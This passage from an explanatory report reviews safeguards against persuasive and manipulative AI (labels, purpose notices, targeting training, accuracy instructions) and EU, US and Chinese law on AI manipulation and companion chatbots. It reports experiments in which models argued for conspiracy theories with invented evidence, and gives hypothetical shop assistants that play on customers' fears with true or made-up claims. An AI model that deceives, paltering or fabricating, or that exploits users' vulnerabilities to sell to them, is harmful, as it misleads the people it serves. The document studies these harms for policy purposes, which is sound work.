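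Earlier research had made labelling look more promising. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human. But people can rate an argument as less persuasive and still change their views because of it, and Gallegos and colleagues measured that change.

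*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them cut its effect by 6.8 points compared with telling them only that it was an AI. People who knew the purpose argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and found the chatbot colder. They stayed in the conversation and wrote slightly more messages than the control group. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a more general warning also helps. The warning said that somebody can prompt a model to persuade people, so its information may be biased or selective.

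Warnings are less effective when people like what they are getting from the AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people who used a flattering AI. The two labels that mentioned sycophancy made the AI seem less objective, but people felt just as understood and its advice influenced them about as much. A warning and "Sponsored" labels also did not reliably protect the book buyers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. People who are told that a chatbot agrees with them too readily may still think it is right this time, without the reason to resist that they would have if they learned it was arguing against them.

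Notices about purpose also depend on an honest operator. A romance scammer won't display one, and a shop has little reason to word its notice clearly unless the law requires it.

### Teaching people to spot targeting

Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, tried to train people to notice when advertisements are tailored to them. They showed 284 young British women ten of the beauty advertisements from Matz and colleagues' Facebook campaign, five for extraverts and five for introverts, and asked which were aimed at someone with their personality. Half the women had first answered eight questions about extraversion and seen their score. This group was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the women who had taken an unrelated test and the 50% expected from guessing.

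A second experiment, with 544 women, showed which part of the training helped. Women who answered the questions without seeing a score were 83% accurate. Those who only read a description of extraversion were 72% accurate, no better than those who read about something irrelevant. People apparently have to think about themselves, and explaining the advertiser's method does not make them do that.

The experiments measured whether women could recognise targeting, but not whether they could resist it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* suggests that recognising targeting is not enough to resist it. In its three studies, 1,767 participants rated real British political advertisements, some of which matched their openness. For half of the matched advertisements, participants did not have to recognise the targeting themselves, because a pop-up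 said that the style seemed tailored to appeal to them and was probably a result of psychological microtargeting.

On a five-point scale, matched advertisements scored 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than mismatched ones, and the pop-up reduced that advantage by 0.03 to 0.06 points. The researchers call this reduction practically zero. However, their test treated any effect smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, so a pop-up could have removed more than half of the advantage from targeting and still been judged negligible. Their estimates show that it removed roughly a quarter on average. The pop-up is therefore a weak safeguard but still has some use, and the advantage from targeting was small even without it.

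Training would be harder to use against a chatbot. The women saw examples of both kinds of advertisement, and the training covered the one trait that mattered. Hanna saw only one version of the conversation, and she could hardly take a questionnaire for every trait, worry and mood the shop's assistant might respond to.

### Requiring accuracy

A safeguard can also act on the model instead of the reader. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false.

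With permission to lie, the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 when it argued against it, so arguing for the truth gave no clear advantage. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the share of false claims among its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief fell to 4.6 points. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

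The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o promoted the theory, but its effect was only 64% as large as before. On these figures, the two effects contributed about equally to the improvement, although Costello and colleagues attribute more of it to the conversations where GPT-4o did not comply.

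The fourth experiment used newer models that were allowed to invent evidence and had no safeguards beyond their built-in ones. The table covers the conversations where the models were told to promote the theory.

| Model | Followed the instruction | Share of claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
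| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. Developers have since replaced all four models, but the result shows that a capable model can have this safeguard built in, and that three of the four companies had not done this. Building it into the model matters because an operator who wants to mislead people will leave an accuracy instruction out of the system prompt. Training can also remove safeguards, and the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without them in their first experiment.

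Corrections helped too. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, participants who had talked to the standard GPT-4o believed the theory slightly less than they had at the start. But the correction came immediately, and from researchers who knew exactly what the model had said.

### When everything in the message is true

Accuracy did not eliminate the effect, because a model can mislead with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. It can stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or place two facts side by side so that they imply something false. In the most accurate quarter of conversations with the standard GPT-4o, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points.

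A true message can also exploit a weakness without implying anything false. The shop's assistant could tell Hanna at one in the morning that poor sleep impairs concentration and that her work trip is on Thursday. Both statements are correct, so they would pass an accuracy rule. They might also pass a check for manipulative cues, because Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as exaggerating or inventing a danger.

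| Safeguard | What it acts on | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Label saying an AI wrote the text | Mistakes about the author | Almost any argument |
| Notice of persuasive purpose | A hidden motive | Advice the person already wants to hear |
| Pop-up or training about targeting | Tailoring to a known trait | Tailoring to a mood or an unlisted trait |
| Accuracy instruction | Falsehood | True statements chosen to mislead or frighten |
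| Check for manipulative cues | Emotional pressure | Pressure that exaggerates nothing |
| Limit on speed and length | The number of claims | One well-chosen sentence |

The most direct safeguard against tailoring is to keep the profile from the model. Experiments that compared a model with and without personal information have in effect tested this. Withholding the information would have made little difference in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, but it more than halved o3's success in Moore and colleagues' game, where the profile contained exactly what the listener valued. Withholding a profile may therefore protect people most when the profile bears directly on the choice they are making, as Hanna's bad nights do when a shop wants to sell her a sleep-tracking ring. But the shop could not withhold what she had just typed, so it would also have to stop rewarding the assistant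 for using that information to make a sale.

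## What does the law forbid?

The European Union bans AI manipulation only when it is likely to cause significant harm, so the travel shop's conversation with Hanna almost certainly falls outside the ban. EU consumer and data protection law has lower thresholds and covers more. Laws on companion chatbots in China and two US states address emotional dependence or self-harm and mostly don't cover shopping assistants.

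| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Could they apply to the shop's assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, bans on manipulation and exploitation | In force since 2 February 2025 | Only if significant harm was likely |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Yes, if it misleads or pressures customers |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act, limits on profiling for advertisements | In force | No, they cover only online platforms |
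| EU Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising | In force since October 2025 | Only if it promotes politics |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed 11 November 2026 | Yes |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed 17 September 2026 | Not for an adult such as Hanna |
| Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York | In force; California signed a stricter law in September 2026 | Probably not |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | No, they exempt customer service |

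### The AI Act's two bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies when four conditions are all met. Somebody must market, supply or use an AI system, and the system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, and the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret each condition. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that these guidelines are not binding.

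**Technique.** The Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. The ban also covers systems that learn to manipulate from training data or human ratings, even if nobody intended it. In one of the Commission's examples, a system secretly detects shoppers' emotions and offers them expensive products when they are most likely to buy. An assistant that sympathises with Hanna because sympathy increases sales is close to this example.

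The technique must cause **distortion**, which means it must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but can consider one individual if the manipulation is highly personalised. They can act before the technique works, so Hanna's refusal to buy the ring would not clear the shop. But a measured shift in opinion would not be enough to prove distortion.

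The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should weigh how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The ban applies only if the system also distorts people's behaviour and the harm is significant, but it does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty or heavy debt. The European Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it, though exploiting loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a). Personality traits are not covered either. A system that singled out anxious people would therefore fall outside Article 5(1)(b), unless their anxiety amounted to a long-term impairment.

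The table applies both bans to four versions of the sleep example.

| What the assistant does | Manipulative or deceptive technique? | Distorted decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathises because that sells, and describes a €250 ring accurately | Arguably | Unlikely | No |
| Frightens customers into buying the ring with a made-up statistic | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Uses the same statistic to sell a €6,000 sleep course to people deep in debt | Yes | Yes | Probably |
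| Plays on fear of a bad night to sell a supplement that reacts dangerously with medicine the customers have mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A made-up statistic might not count as a deceptive technique if the model produced it by accident and its provider had warned users about such errors and taken precautions against them.

The European Commission considers a companion app likely to be lawful if its humanlike manner merely makes it more engaging, but an app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, could break the ban. The Commission's guidelines allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the benefit to their health outweighs some temporary discomfort. Philosophers who think manipulation is wrong because of how it influences people would object to that, but under the AI Act, whether manipulation is lawful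 depends mainly on its outcome.

### Small losses spread over many people

Suppose the assistant frightens a million customers into buying a useless €250 ring. Together they lose €250 million, but few of them suffer a loss that a regulator would call significant. The guidelines are unclear about such cases, because they treat the number of victims as relevant but also require the effect on each individual to be "material and significant". Under the guidelines, regulators should also read the bans narrowly, because the fines are the highest in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

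Small harms to the same person are easier to count, because Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes harms that accumulate over time. If the assistant sold Hanna something useless every week for three years, the total harm might qualify.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits the million rings better because it does not require significant harm. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way, so the directive can cover true but slanted statements that a rule against false statements would miss.

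The proposed Digital Fairness Act would replace the directive. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would forbid traders to run online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and would let the Commission itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including lost time. That is about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people, the kind of loss that the AI Act's threshold excludes. The estimate also covers many practices that don't involve AI, such as subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

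A 2026 revision of the AI Act left the two bans in place. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as simplifications that keep the law's main provisions, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval in June. The revision added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that this ban took effect on 2 December, the same day the grace period ended for older generative systems to mark their output as AI-generated in machine-readable form.

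No regulator appears to have fined anyone under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) yet. The best-known European penalty against a companion chatbot came under an older law, the GDPR. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, partly because the company had no adequate way to check users' ages.

### Limits on building the profile

EU law also restricts profiling itself, whether or not it causes harm. The GDPR generally forbids companies from processing data about health, political opinions, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that this rule can also cover data that reveals such facts indirectly.

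Big Five scores are not on that list. If the shop records that Hanna seems high in neuroticism, it is processing ordinary personal data, but if it infers that she has insomnia or depression, it is processing health data. The same remarks about sleep suggest both, so a model doesn't separate the two inferences. Even for an ordinary personality score, the shop would still have to be open about how it uses the score, have a legal basis for it, and stop using it for direct marketing if Hanna objected.

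The Digital Services Act goes further for online platforms such as social networks, which may not show advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, or show minors any advertisement based on profiling. A shop that runs its own assistant is not a platform, because it does not publish other people's posts. The Digital Fairness Act would extend both bans to all traders. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option also included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in general, but this ban is missing from the proposed article. It would have covered anxious customers, who are not on the AI Act's list.

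Political advertising has the strictest rules. Under Regulation 2024/900, a campaign may target online advertisements with personal data only if the data came from the targeted people themselves, with their explicit consent. It may not profile them using sensitive data at all. Sensitive data includes political opinions, so this rules out much ordinary targeting of supporters. Cambridge Analytica's method would have broken these rules, because it predicted personality scores for the friends of people who had used an app.

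### Is a chatbot's political answer an advertisement?

The regulation usually doesn't cover unpaid messages, but lack of payment alone doesn't exclude them. It covers messages spread for a political actor, and messages that are both likely and designed to influence votes or legislation. Political advertisers normally pay for such messages, but the definition also includes messages they produce in-house.

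If Hanna asks a general-purpose assistant how two parties differ on pensions, a balanced answer is not designed to influence her vote. A slanted answer might influence it, but was not designed to if the slant arose by accident in training. If the company told the assistant to favour one side in order to sway an election or a law, it would probably be producing political advertising and would have to label it. Velez and colleagues gave their covert assistant a similar instruction about basic income. An outsider would struggle to prove that a slant was deliberate, because the answer can read exactly like one slanted by accident.

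### Companion chatbots in the United States and China

Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to remind users at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. A similar California law, in effect since January 2026, gives children extra protection and lets people who are harmed sue. Both laws exempt chatbots that only provide customer service.

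California went further on 10 September 2026, when its governor signed Adam's Law. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after what Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) describes as coaching by a chatbot. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026). They must also assess risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, according to Brinsa's *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (2026). Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) reports that the wider package of bills limits the length of chatbot sessions.

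Federal regulators have relied on the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which the FTC applied to Cambridge Analytica. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry, which carried no penalty, and ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and profit from users' engagement. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, though the order's plan for a national law would leave state child safety rules in place.

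China's rules deal with manipulation more directly. They forbid providers from flattering users excessively, inducing emotional dependence that damages real relationships, or using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights, according to 郭 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, a Chinese newspaper report. Providers also may not aim to control users' psychology or replace their social lives, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that services must remind users after two hours of continuous use and show a pop-up when someone seems dependent. Minors may not have AI romantic partners or virtual relatives, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). The rules have already affected the market.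 Xinhua reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's largest AI services, had recently announced that they were suspending their AI agent features.

The EU's proposed KIDS Act would forbid chatbots open to minors from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, the chatbots also could not reuse what a child told them in earlier conversations. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that memory can also protect a child, for example one who mentioned suicidal thoughts the night before. The proposal makes an exception for safety.

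Some of these measures may do less than lawmakers hope. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, an AI's memory had no detectable effect on how likeable people found it, while a friendly manner clearly increased attachment. The participants were adults, so children may differ, but the trial suggests that the KIDS Act's rule on simulated relationships matters more than its rule on memory. Reminders that a chatbot is an AI also seem to offer little protection against persuasion, since similar labels barely changed the effect of written messages.

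### The dispute over stronger rules

Supporters of regulation argue that people cannot defend themselves against influence they don't notice, and most of the book buyers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment did not notice it. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the Digital Fairness Act but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. Private conversations add to the problem because journalists, rivals and parents cannot see them. Brinsa argues that companies' published safety principles never described what a chatbot did when it talked to a teenager alone at night.

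Critics can reply that the central terms are too vague to enforce fairly. China's rules depend on what counts as an "unreasonable" decision, and the KIDS Act on when attachment becomes dependency. Roeingh observes that a companion which comforts a lonely teenager is useful because it engages the emotions, and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, find significant advances in the proposal but think parts of it need clarification. A cautious company might respond to vague rules by making its chatbot cold to everyone.

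Bans on manipulation also raise concerns about free expression. China's ban on emotional manipulation appears in a list that begins with content that harms the nation's honour or incites people to overthrow the socialist system, so a regulator can use the same powers against dissent. In the United States, the constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts have not settled how far that protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat such output as protected speech.

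Strict rules could also prevent useful tailoring, such as an explanation that suits a person's knowledge or advice that takes account of an illness. They can require more profiling, because a company that must not exploit vulnerable customers may first have to find out who they are. The Digital Fairness Act avoids this by not obliging traders to collect extra data, but that also makes its protections easier to escape. Adam's Law has the opposite drawback, because an operator that wants to treat adults as adults has to establish everyone's age.

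These objections are weaker against a duty to archive a chatbot's instructions and the measure used to select its replies. Inspectors could discover that a shop had told its assistant to promote a ring without having to define dependency or read anyone's conversations.
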